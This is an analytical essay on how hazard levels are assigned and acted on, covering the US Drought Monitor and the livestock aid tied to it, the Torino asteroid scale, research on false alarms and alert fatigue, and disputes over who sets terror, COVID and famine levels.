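Suppose that in one county in July, rainfall over the past three months is at the 4th percentile, soil moisture at the 12th and streamflow at the 25th. Rainfall points to D3, soil moisture to D1 and streamflow to D0. The 2017 scheme advises authors to go mostly by the majority of the indicators and by local observations, but here no two indicators agree. Simple formulas don't settle the matter either:

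| Formula | Result | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Use the driest indicator | 4 | D3 |
| Use the middle indicator | 12 | D1 |
| Average all three equally | 13.7 | D1 |
| Weight rainfall 60%, soil 30%, streamflow 10% | 8.5 | D2 |
| Weight rainfall 20%, soil 30%, streamflow 50% | 16.9 | D1 |

These weights are invented, and averaging percentiles is crude, but the disagreement is realistic. Heavy weight on rainfall suits a short drought that threatens pasture, and on streamflow a long one that threatens water supplies, so an author has to work out which kind the county is having. If melting snow from distant mountains feeds the river, for instance, its flow is a poor guide to the state of the county's grass.

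If the county was at D0 on last week's map, the one-step convention allows nothing worse than D1. If it was at D1, the author could defend either D1 or D2, and local reports count most in this case. News that ranchers are buying hay and that their ponds have dried up would support D2, while news of green pastures would support staying at D1. The reports couldn't justify D4, because no indicator is near it. In WeatherNation's *The Making of the Weekly Drought Map*, Heim describes weighing all the evidence in his head and then making "a judgment call".

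### What D2 is worth

The choice between D1 and D2 has a price. Under the federal Livestock Forage Disaster Program, ranchers in a county that the map puts in severe drought during the normal grazing season can claim payments towards their feed costs. Farm Service Agency's *Livestock Forage Disaster Program (LFP)* gives the current triggers:

| Category and duration | Monthly payments |
|---|---|
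| D2 for four consecutive weeks | 1 |
| D2 for seven out of eight consecutive weeks | 2 |
| D3 at any time | 3 |
| D3 for four weeks, or D4 at any time | 4 |
| D4 for four weeks, not necessarily consecutive | 5 |

Until this year the first payment required eight weeks at D2. Congress cut this to four weeks in July 2025, and the final rule, *Supplemental Disaster Assistance Programs, Marketing Assistance Loans, and Sugar Provisions* (Federal Register, 2026), applies the change from the 2026 programme year. USDA expects the change to cost about $343 million a year (Zajkowski, 2026, *Safety Net Programs Expand for Drought*). USDA must pay any eligible producer who makes a valid application, so officials have no discretion to refuse (Congressional Research Service, *Livestock Forage Disaster Program (LFP)*).

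Each monthly payment is 60% of a month's feed cost, up to a yearly limit of $125,000 per person. A rancher with a monthly feed cost of $10,000 would get nothing at D1, however long it lasted. Four weeks at D2 would bring $6,000, a single week at D3 $18,000, and four weeks at D4 $30,000. The map also helps determine eligibility for emergency loans and the tax treatment of animals that ranchers had to sell because of drought. Its publishers say that it "does not in itself trigger any political actions". That is true only in the sense that Congress and the agencies wrote the triggers, since an author who moves a line on the map knows how the change will affect aid.

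The authors are also easy to find, because each map carries its author's name and contact details. David Simeral, one of the authors in 2018, told NPR that the process was "physically and emotionally draining". Dartmouth's *U.S. Drought-Monitoring System Outpaced by Climate Changes* (2024) lists "advocacy from local politicians" alongside rainfall and reservoir levels among what the experts receive each week.

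The money also makes local knowledge harder to use. Greene and Crimmins (2024), in *Experiences with Drought and the Livestock Forage Program in Arizona*, interviewed seven ranchers and seven land managers or climate specialists. They report that contributors to the map are wary of some local accounts because the people giving them may be paid if the category rises, and that the map's authors are reluctant to depart far from measured rainfall and temperature. One rancher had filed monthly reports, seen no effect, and decided everyone was wasting their time. This is a serious problem for defenders of judgement, whose best argument is that local people see what instruments miss.

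The Arizona interviews also include accounts of payments arriving when ranchers had plenty of grass and water, so the errors go in both directions. None of this proves that money has distorted the map, but the new rule offers a way to check. If authors respond to the payments, then after the change, D2 spells that last just over four weeks should become more common than spells that last just under four.

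### Could a computer draw the map?

NASA scientists have measured how much of the map the data can account for. Yatheendradas, Mocko and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Selected Drought Indicators for the United States Drought*, compared 113 indicators with the maps of 2006 to 2019. For each indicator, they calculated how far knowing its value reduces uncertainty about the map's category:

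share explained = (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) / uncertainty before

A share of 0 means the indicator gives no information about the category, and 1 means it fully determines the category. *Analyzing Drought Indicator Relevance by Region and Season*, from NIDIS, the federal drought information service that funded the work, reports that the best single indicators reach only about 0.4. The best fifteen together reach 0.55 to 0.75, depending on region and season, and all 113 together reach 0.65 to 0.80.

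Judgement may account for only some of the missing 20 to 35%. The study left out some of the data that authors use, including reservoir levels, so part of the gap may come from measurements the researchers didn't have. Inconsistency between authors could also explain some of it, but there seems to be no published study comparing maps that two authors made from the same week's data.

A machine-learning study came much closer to copying the map. Hatami Bahman Beiglou, Luo and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of the US Drought Monitor Maps With Machine Learning*, used 731 weekly maps from 2000 to 2013. They scored each method from 0 to 1, giving credit both for finding the places in each category and for not putting other places there. These are the average scores for their best model, along with a baseline that simply repeats last week's map:

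| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Eight drought measures for the same place | 0.77 |
| The same measures, including neighbouring places | 0.90 |
| Last week's map, unchanged | 0.91 |
| All of these together | 0.96 |

The score of 0.96 is weaker evidence for automation than it looks, because assuming that nothing had changed since last week scored 0.91 without any drought data. The best model also began each week from a map that a human author had just corrected. Small errors might build up if it had to start from its own previous map, but the study didn't test this. The researchers picked their test weeks at random, so the model had often trained on the weeks just before and after, which makes the test easy for a hazard that changes slowly. Training on the early years and testing on the later ones would have been harder and more informative.

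Both studies treat the map as the right answer, so a formula would score worse in either study each time it improved on the map.

### Crops and a drying climate

Harvests give a more independent check. *Estimating the Impact of Drought on Agriculture Using the U.S. Drought Monitor* (Kuwayama, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) compared the map with county crop records from 2001 to 2013. Each extra week of drought was associated with a fall in corn and soybean yields of 0.1 to 1.2% in counties without irrigation and 0.1 to 0.5% in counties with it. In unirrigated parts of the Midwest, an extra week in the highest drought category was associated with a fall of as much as 8%, though some regions showed no effect. Farm income hardly changed, perhaps because of insurance, aid and higher prices.

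Rainfall and temperature explained most of the variation in yields, but the map accounted for further losses that they did not. So the map beats a formula based on those two measurements alone, though it might not beat one that also included soil moisture and satellite images of vegetation, which the map's authors consult too.

The map does less well against its own definitions. D4 should occur no more than 2% of the time, or less than six months in the 23 years from 2000 to 2022. Parts of the West spent up to 18% of that period in D4, or about four years, according to NIDIS's *Emerging Climate Trends Make Monitoring Drought More Complex* (2024). The study behind this figure found that the categories generally matched drier soils and hotter weather, which suggests that the climate changed while the thresholds stayed the same, rather than that the map's authors were generous because of the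 aid payments. Justin Mankin, the study's senior author, asks in Dartmouth's account what use a map is to decision-makers if it is "red everywhere all of the time".

A formula with the same thresholds would saturate in the same way. Its designers could compare each week with recent decades only, which would make D4 rare again, but the map would no longer show that a region had become drier. They would have to decide whether the scale should measure departure from recent conditions or from earlier ones, and they couldn't settle this with data alone. The choice also matters for the budget. Hrozencik and Perez-Quesda project that yearly spending on the forage programme will rise by 45 to 135% by 2100, depending on greenhouse gas emissions.

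### An asteroid at level 3

Astronomers use almost no judgement when they assign an asteroid a danger level. They use the Torino Scale, which the planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised and a conference in Turin adopted in 1999. An asteroid's level, from 0 to 10, depends on the probability that it will hit Earth and the energy it would release. Anyone who has both numbers can read the level off a published chart. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain, in order of size.

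A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Its brightness suggested that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and early calculations showed that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January 2025 the estimated chance passed 1%, which put the asteroid at level 3. The only asteroid to have ranked higher is Apophis, which briefly reached level 4 in 2004. NASA's estimate for 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week it had dropped to 0.004%, and the asteroid was at level 0.

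This pattern of a rise and then a collapse is normal. Suppose an asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if it lies on that line, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. Better observations might shorten the line to 400,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid's course hasn't changed. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance falls to zero. Of 1,000 asteroids that start at 1.3%, about 400 would reach 3.2% and about 13 would hit.

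Newspapers called 2024 YR4 a "city killer" and reported each increase in the estimated chance of impact as if the danger were growing. The level stayed at 3 from late January until the estimate fell sharply, so the changing percentages drove the daily coverage. Chinese authorities advertised for planetary-defence staff in February, which reporters connected with the asteroid. Many people on social media joked about it, and there was little sign of panic. There was also nothing for the public to do nearly eight years before the possible impact.

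By the usual definition this was a false alarm, since no harm will follow. But astronomers had already stated in the official description of level 3 that new observations would most likely lower the object to level 0, and they did. That left astronomers in a much better position than DHS was in when it ended an orange alert without being able to explain what had happened to the threat.

The scale is precise only about the risks its designers chose to include. Later in 2025, the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to about 4%. Debris from such an impact might have threatened satellites, but the asteroid stayed at level 0 because the scale covers only collisions with Earth.

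### Where a formula is enough

The Torino Scale works as a formula because its two inputs, impact probability and energy, describe the danger itself. Gravity determines where an asteroid will go, several teams calculate its orbit independently, and a few more nights of observation usually settle whether it will hit Earth. People still had to choose 1% as a threshold and decide how to weigh probability against energy. They made those decisions once, in advance, so lobbying astronomers could not have moved 2024 YR4 from level 3 to level 2.

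Drought has no single quantity like that. DTN's *Ag Weather Forum* (2026) gives the example of a farmer in central Illinois whose fields have just flooded after six inches of rain. The map still shows the area in drought because its long-term deficit is large and the crop is still suffering. A formula based on the past month would take the area out of drought, while one based on the past year would keep it in, and each would be right for some purposes. The Arizona interviewees also described a shortage of weather stations, especially on tribal lands, and counties so large and mountainous that one end can get heavy rain while the other gets almost none. Analysts who classify famines have similar trouble with missing data.

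A formula is enough when the data are complete and its inputs either measure the harm directly or are linked to it by a well-tested theory. When the inputs are indirect measures that often conflict, someone has to weigh them, as the IPCC's experts do for climate risks.

The aid payments have a narrower purpose than the map. Ranchers need help when grass fails, which is one kind of drought damage among many, and some of those whom Greene and Crimmins interviewed wanted a trigger based on forage alone. But forage is hard to measure. One satellite system estimates it only at the end of the growing season, and another gives very uncertain figures. USDA used satellite images for a pasture insurance scheme in the 2010s and later switched to a rainfall index. If the measurements improve, a computed trigger would mean that the map authors' judgement no longer determined payments, so they could trust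 what ranchers tell them.

Meanwhile, the map's publishers could show a computed category beside the author's. This would take little extra work, because NOAA and the National Drought Mitigation Center already calculate blends of short-term and long-term indicators. Anyone could then see where the two categories differed and, after a few years, use harvest and pasture records to check how often the author's had been more accurate.

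## Do false alarms and unchanging levels make people stop responding?

Forecasters often worry that people who have experienced several false alarms will ignore the next warning. This is called the cry-wolf hypothesis, after Aesop's fable. In Carnation, Washington, an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but nobody joined him. One resident admits in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, although waiting is probably the wrong decision.

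That resident no longer trusts the siren, but people can also ignore a warning they do trust. They may get used to a level that never changes, and Americans had years to get used to the yellow terror level. Or they may notice a level and believe it, but do nothing because nobody has told them what to do. Whoever runs the scale might restore trust by reducing false alarms, but that wouldn't make people notice a level that has stayed the same for seven years.

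### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for tornado strength, warning length and other factors, it found 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

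Casualty counts don't depend on anyone's memory, which is a strength of this study. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. Tornadoes may also be harder to survive in places where they are harder to forecast. The Southeast, for example, has many short-lived tornadoes and many mobile homes.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or warnings and asked what they had done. They found that a county false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Yet people seemed unaware of the ratio. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although most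 of the areas had ratios above 50%.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in an online survey of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. On average, people guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 88%. Neither the true false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a past warning. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% agreed they would second-guess it.

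The results conflict partly because the false-alarm ratio barely varied in the southeastern surveys. It was high almost everywhere, which makes its effect hard to detect, and about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. Trainor and colleagues had only 17 counties, so some other difference between, say, the Bronx and rural Oklahoma could easily look like an effect of false alarms.

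The studies also measured different things. People may say that a false alarm would make them more careful because that sounds sensible. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the telephone interviews, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% described one that nobody should have issued. Both count as false alarms in official statistics, but only the second kind gives people much reason to distrust the forecaster.

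Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly *more* likely to have taken action. This may be because people who often take shelter have more false alarms to remember.

Some people stay put during warnings for reasons other than distrust. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on 22 January 2017. Forecasters issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the south of the state that day, but the survivors kept following the threat closely. Many had no safe place to go. Eleven of the dead were in two mobile-home parks without storm shelters. Survivors can't speak for the people who died, but their accounts show that an outsider could easily mistake a lack of shelter for complacency.

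False alarms probably do reduce sheltering, since the casualty figures and the telephone interviews both suggest it. But none of these studies shows that the public has stopped paying attention to warnings, even where nearly all of them are false. The National Weather Service has nevertheless raised its threshold for warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that the agency's forecasting skill hadn't improved, so reducing false alarms meant missing more tornadoes.

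### Sixty nights of road salt

In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of false alarms and keep everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students run a town's road maintenance for 60 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. By the cost-loss rule, the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer gave them advice, and the researchers varied the chance at which it recommended salt:

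| Recommends salt from | Nights it recommended salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means students made the recommended choice no more often than others who never saw the advice. Compliance was lower with 38 false alarms than with 29. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes this cry-wolf effect as moderate. But the computer with the fewest false alarms had no influence, perhaps because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

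Roulston and Smith had suggested setting the threshold above the cost-loss ratio to keep people's trust. In this experiment, raising it from 20% to 30%, which modestly reduced the number of false alarms, made no significant difference. Too many false alarms did do harm, however, which helps to explain why people cite the experiment on both sides of the debate about false alarms.

### When the alarm never stops

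To study habituation separately from trust, researchers need a case where people stop responding to alarms that are still accurate, and the war in Ukraine comes close to one. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) uses data from 17 million mobile devices during more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly after an alert at first, but much less by late summer.

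The researchers tested other explanations for the fading response. If people had switched to underground shelters, their phones should have shown a drop in altitude, but those drops faded too. If people had begun sheltering in their own homes, those who were out when the alert came should have kept moving, but they slowed down just as much as everyone else. The response also faded where alerts were more accurate, so false alarms don't seem to explain the decline. The response was weakest where people had recently spent the longest under alert.

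Van Dijcke and colleagues call this alert fatigue. They estimate that the public's response to the alerts prevented 35 to 45% of potential civilian casualties, and that a further 8 to 15% of civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. Phone data can't show why people responded less, and some may have reasonably concluded that their own street was safe. The fatigue wasn't permanent, since the response was nearly twice as large on days when the government also sent a special nationwide warning about Russian operations.

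Responses to later messages can weaken for reasons other than fatigue. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) reports that during the February 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile, the first evacuation text cut phone connections in the warned areas by 80% within an hour and a half, and later texts had less effect. Many of the people who would have obeyed a later text had presumably already left.

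Changing the message often can also tire people. *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others* found that people in Britain blamed their fatigue during COVID-19 on frequent announcements about rules that kept changing.

### What to put beside the level

Adding a probability helped in both of the main laboratory tests. In the salting experiment, when students whose computer used the correct 20% threshold saw the chance of freezing as well as its advice, their compliance score rose from 1.11 to 1.20, and the average expected cost of their decisions fell from $1,050 to $991 a night. Salting every night would have cost $1,000, so students who saw only the advice would have done better to always salt.

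Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students decide 100 times whether to pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. In one version protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of loss was above 75%. In the rounds when students should have paid, this is how often they did:

| Information | Paid for protection |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Advice only | 62% |
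| Probability only | 88% |
| Both | 82% |

In every format, wrong forecasts made students less likely to act on the next alarm. The study estimates that each earlier error lowered the odds of acting by roughly 5% when students could see the probability and 9% when they had only advice. The drop was probably smaller with probabilities because an 80% forecast includes the chance that nothing happens, which "pay now" leaves out.

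Probabilities can also discourage people from acting. In earlier experiments with the salting task, salting was the cheaper choice when the chance of freezing was above 17%. Students who saw a chance just above that threshold salted *less* often than students who saw only a temperature, probably because a one-in-five chance looked safe to them. Writing "20 out of 100 days like this" instead of "20%" made little difference to decisions overall.

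Explaining the advice helped much less than giving the probability. Bolton and Katok told some students exactly how the advice was calculated, and found little evidence that this could replace the probability. In the salting task, explaining the arithmetic or the long-run savings did not improve decisions. However, these explanations gave reasons to trust the method, and neither experiment tested giving a reason for the alarm itself, such as a recent attack abroad.

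Instructions seem to matter more than persuasion. FREE Network's *Saving Lives During War* (2025) describes a July 2022 experiment with 2,006 Ukrainians from regions affected by the fighting. They considered messages with a clear evacuation plan much more effective, while changes in persuasive framing made little difference. The experiment measured opinions of the messages, not whether people left. In *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), only 42% of participants took the recommended action within 20 minutes of a text reading "Flood risk in your area". The text gave people very little to act on, but this was a simulation, so it is weak evidence about real floods.

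Small changes in wording may go unnoticed. *Tornadoes Without Warning*, which includes a survey of 287 residents of Knox County, found that adding "tornado possible" to a severe storm warning had little effect on how people saw the risk.

The evidence on colours and labels is thinner. A problem with "moderate" is that it ranks differently on different scales. It is the second-highest of five levels in US storm outlooks, but the second-lowest of five on Britain's terrorism scale. A moderate storm outlook was in force when the first of the two Georgia tornadoes killed 11 people. Someone who hears the word without seeing the scale could easily think the danger is small.

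It is less clear whether people who can see the whole scale treat its middle as safe. The salting results suggest that they might, if a middle level feels like a low probability. The COVID-19 tiers in England suggest the opposite, since many people in the "medium" tier thought the rules were stricter than they were. However, "medium" was the lowest tier, and the survey asked about rules rather than danger. A direct test would describe the same danger to everyone, vary only its colour and its position on the scale, and record who took precautions.

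### Dangers that may happen only once

People can learn a lot from a tornado siren's record. If officials say the siren is right half the time, ten false alarms in a row would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so residents who hear ten have good reason to doubt that figure. People can learn much less about a rare catastrophe from a quiet period. Suppose they think the yearly chance of one is either 1% or 0.1%, and consider the two equally likely. Thirty quiet years have a 74% chance of occurring if the higher figure is right and a 97% chance if the lower one is, so afterward people should still give the higher figure a 43% chance of being right.

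In practice, people may relax much more than that. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) studied North Korean defectors in China, who live with a constant risk of surveillance and get no official warnings about it. Some became less afraid after learning something specific about the threat, and took more precise precautions. Others relaxed because time had passed and nothing had visibly gone wrong. This is risky because a digital trace left today may do no harm until someone inspects the device much later.

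For a danger that may happen only once, habituation is probably a bigger problem than loss of trust through false alarms, because decades can pass in which nothing seems to happen and there may be few separate alarms to prove false. The Ukrainian evidence is the most relevant because it concerns a long alarm, though people in Ukraine could see and hear the attacks.

The case for publishing probabilities carries over less well to global risks. Students in the experiments saw dozens of forecasts and learned immediately whether each was right. Nobody can check a forecast of a unique event that way. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is also usually low, and low probabilities discouraged students from taking worthwhile precautions. A declaring body that publishes a 2% chance should therefore also state what it thinks people should do about it.

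*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of elevated risk, like fire-danger ratings, rather than as predictions. People would have less reason to call an alert false when no eruption follows. But a warning of elevated risk can stay in force indefinitely, as the yellow terror level did, so this approach protects trust but makes habituation more likely.

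## Who should have the power to change the level?

People's trust in an alert level depends partly on who they think changed it and why. A member of the President's cabinet controlled the US terror alerts, and many Americans suspected political motives behind them.

Politicians still have a good claim to that control. A higher level can close restaurants or ground flights, so whoever raises it is deciding how much other people should give up to avoid a risk. Voters can remove a minister who decides badly, but not an epidemiologist. Ministers also control the police, the budget and the borders, so they can make sure the government acts when the level changes.

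The case for letting independent specialists set the level is that ministers face elections and worry about trade, which could sway their decision. In 2009, several governments lobbied WHO to put off phase 6. People are also more likely to believe specialists who gain nothing from the choice of level, although specialists can have interests of their own and may give too much weight to the danger they study.

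The cost-loss rule suggests dividing the work between specialists and politicians. Specialists are best placed to estimate the probability of harm. Politicians have a better claim to judge the cost of protection and the size of the loss, because these depend partly on what people value. This division is hard to keep when a single level is used both to describe the danger and to set the rules.

### Pressure before an election

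On 29 October 2004, four days before the US presidential election, Osama bin Laden appeared in a new video. Tom Ridge, then Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote in his memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, that Attorney General John Ashcroft "strongly urged" a higher terror level at a meeting of security officials and that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld supported him (passage reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Ridge*, 2009). Ridge objected, and the level didn't change. He wrote that the episode persuaded him to go through with his plan to leave the government, and he resigned a month later.

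Ridge wondered in the book whether politics lay behind the request, but he had no direct evidence of his colleagues' motives. He soon retreated, telling an interviewer "I'm not second-guessing my colleagues", according to ABC News' *Ridge backpedals on pressure to raise terror alert level*. Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, denied that politics played any role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush’s homeland security secretary speaks out on terror alerts*. The Washington Times (2009) defended Ashcroft and Rumsfeld, saying they feared an attack around the election. That fear was reasonable, since Islamist bombers had attacked trains in Madrid three days before Spain's election in March 2004.

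More damagingly, Ridge also came to regret some wording in the alert of 1 August 2004, issued just after the Democrats had nominated John Kerry, because he thought that wording might have been politically motivated (Los Angeles Times, *Did the Bush White House slant terror alerts to defeat John Kerry?*, 2009). It credited the President's leadership for the intelligence behind the warning. The intelligence was unusually specific, so the alert could have been justified even if the praise was political. The alert stayed in force until eight days after the election, and nobody outside the government could tell whether that timing was a coincidence.

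The sociologist Robb Willer compared government terror warnings with Gallup polls from 2001 to 2004 and found that President Bush's approval rose by nearly three points on average in the week after a warning. The effect is hard to separate from the events around each warning. The orange alert of March 2003 began in the week of the Iraq invasion, and the one in December came about a week after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Even if the warnings themselves raised Bush's approval, that would show that politicians had a motive to misuse them, but not that anyone did.

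Ridge's refusal shows that a minister can resist his colleagues. But the President could dismiss him at any time, and the public heard about the argument only five years later.

### Ireland turns down level 5

In September 2020 the Irish government published a plan with five levels of COVID-19 restrictions. On 4 October its public health advisers (NPHET) recommended moving the whole country to level 5. Only essential shops would stay open, and people could exercise only within 5 km of home. The advisers called the move the "only opportunity" to bring infections back under control, according to The Irish Post's *Irish government rejects advice from NPHET to impose Level Five restrictions*. On 5 October, after the leaders of the three governing parties had questioned the chief medical officer for more than two hours, the cabinet put every county at level 3 instead.

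Leo Varadkar, the deputy prime minister, defended the decision on television that night. He told RTÉ (2020) that the recommendation had come "out of the blue", and that nothing had happened in the three days since the advisers' last meeting to justify it. The government also argued that level 5 didn't fit the plan it had agreed with the advisers, and it was worried about jobs. The Journal reports a restaurant association's estimate that level 3 alone would put 180,000 people out of work. In remarks quoted by Hot Press (2020), Varadkar argued for political control on the grounds that none of the advisers would have to tell anyone they were losing their job, whereas politicians could see the bigger picture.

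On 15 October the advisers recommended level 5 again, and four days later the prime minister, Micheál Martin, announced it. The reversal makes the advisers look right, and the delay may have led to deaths. But the first decision may still have been reasonable, because nobody knows whether level 3 would have been enough with more time, or whether an earlier lockdown would have been shorter.

The cabinet did meet one important standard by explaining its decision, so the Irish public could find out what the advisers had recommended and why ministers had refused. But the scale couldn't show the disagreement. Its levels stood for restrictions, so the 3 out of 5 reflected what the cabinet would accept, even though its own specialists thought the situation called for a 5. A separate measure of danger would have let the advisers publish their assessment and left ministers free to reject the lockdown.

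### Britain's threat level

Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) sets the terrorism threat level independently of ministers, who control policy and spending. JTAC is based at the headquarters of MI5, the domestic security service, and has staff from 16 departments and agencies, according to Q Radio.

The level is now "severe", the second highest of five, meaning an attack is highly likely in the next six months. JTAC raised it from "substantial" on 30 April 2026 after a stabbing in Golders Green, north London. Officials said another reason was that the threat from individuals and small groups had been rising for some time. In October the head of MI5 still described an attack as highly likely, according to Stanisland Magazine's *MI5’s Latest Warning Raises Concern of Far-Right Attacks* (2026).

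The government has published the level since August 2006:

| Level | When it applied |
|---|---|
| Critical | Four times, for less than a week each: August 2006, June–July 2007, May 2017, September 2017 |
| Severe | Otherwise from August 2006 to July 2009, January 2010 to July 2011, August 2014 to November 2019, November 2020 to February 2021, November 2021 to February 2022, and since April 2026 |
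| Substantial | The rest of the time |
| Moderate, low | Never |

JTAC has raised Britain's threat level nine times and lowered it nine times, while the American national level didn't move in its last seven years. It probably helps that British ministers don't have to take the blame if an attack follows a reduction. It also helps that a lower level doesn't oblige anyone to remove a barrier or send police home. Even so, Britain's bottom two levels have been as useless as green and blue were in the United States.

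Independent analysts can still be wrong. JTAC lowered the level, which was then secret, in May 2005. Six weeks later, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. A parliamentary committee found the reduction reasonable given the available intelligence and unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the attack. In November 2021, JTAC raised the level to "severe" only after two attacks within a month.

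The public also has to take JTAC's judgement largely on trust. MI5 calls the review process "systematic, comprehensive and rigorous", but the thresholds and intelligence are unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether JTAC applies its definitions consistently. JTAC is independent of ministers but not of the security services. Secrecy may be unavoidable with terrorism, but analysts who classify famines publish far more of their evidence, and governments have attacked them for it.

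### Five phases of hunger

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and others that grades hunger in more than 30 countries. Analysts developed it in Somalia in 2004. Its scale has five phases:

| Phase | Condition of households | Acutely malnourished children | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minimal | Can meet their basic needs | Under 5% | Under 0.5 |
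| 2, stressed | Have just enough food but can't afford some other essentials | 5–10% | Under 0.5 |
| 3, crisis | Go short of food, or avoid it only by selling things they need | 10–15% | 0.5–1 |
| 4, emergency | Have large gaps in their food, or avoid them only by desperate measures | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5, famine | Have almost no food and face starvation | 30% or more | 2 or more |

An area's phase is normally the worst one that affects at least a fifth of its population. For famine, the area must pass three thresholds: at least 20% of households with an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children acutely malnourished, and at least two deaths a day per 10,000 people from hunger, alone or combined with disease. If analysts have clear evidence for only two, they can still classify the area as "famine with reasonable evidence" when they judge that it has probably passed the third.

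A working group in each country, often led by the government, does the first analysis. If it finds famine or can't agree, the IPC's global office asks a Famine Review Committee of outside specialists to check the evidence before publication. The office or an IPC partner can also request a review without waiting for the working group. The partnership's fact sheet, IPC (2024), says that the IPC only classifies famines and leaves it to governments and international agencies to "declare" them, but few people outside the field notice the difference.

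The death threshold is the main reason a finding comes late. The IPC acknowledges in its own fact sheet that "many people will have died by the time a famine is declared". Malnutrition develops only after people have run short of food, most deaths come later still, and analysts then need time to measure them. The committee's review of Gaza in August 2025 took 18 days from activation to publication. In a hypothetical district of 500,000 people, the threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day means 100 deaths a day, so 1,800 people would die during a review of that length. Later research on Somalia suggests that about half of the roughly 250,000 deaths in the crisis of 2010 to 2012 came before the famine finding of July 2011.

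Phase 5 is therefore a poor warning. Phases 3 and 4, and the IPC's statements that an area is at "risk of famine", are meant to bring help sooner. Donors who wait for the word "famine" will respond after much of the harm has happened.

### Three governments that objected

Governments can also prevent a finding by keeping analysts away from the evidence. During the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, the IPC estimated in mid-2021 that about 353,000 people faced catastrophic hunger. Its report, IPC (2021), warned of a risk of famine and noted that Ethiopia's government had not endorsed it. Ethiopian officials denied a serious food shortage and pointed to aid deliveries. In July, according to FSIN, the review committee saw a medium to high risk of famine in three of four scenarios, but nobody ever classified a famine.

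Mark Lowcock, a former head of UN humanitarian affairs, told Devex that Ethiopia's government had blocked a famine declaration. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* argues that the siege of Tigray kept out data collectors as well as aid, making famine easier to deny. It adds that the standard indicators work better for villagers and displaced people than for civil servants and traders who have lost their salaries or bank accounts. World Peace Foundation (2024) estimates 336,000 deaths in Tigray between 2020 and 2022. The estimate can't replace the missing surveys, but if it is even roughly right, Tigray was one of the worst misses in the IPC's history.

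Sudan's government went further and left the system. On 23 December 2024, the day before the IPC was due to report famine in five areas, the agriculture minister suspended Sudan's participation and accused the IPC of "issuing unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024). In a letter described by Common Dreams, the minister complained that the analysts lacked current figures on malnutrition and crops, that the harvest had been good, and that nobody could collect reliable data in areas held by the rebel Rapid Support Forces. The complaint about missing data was fair in principle, but Reuters had found that the government obstructed the IPC's work earlier that year, delaying a famine finding for the Zamzam camp by months. The committee was able to publish its findings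 anyway because it didn't need Sudan's consent.

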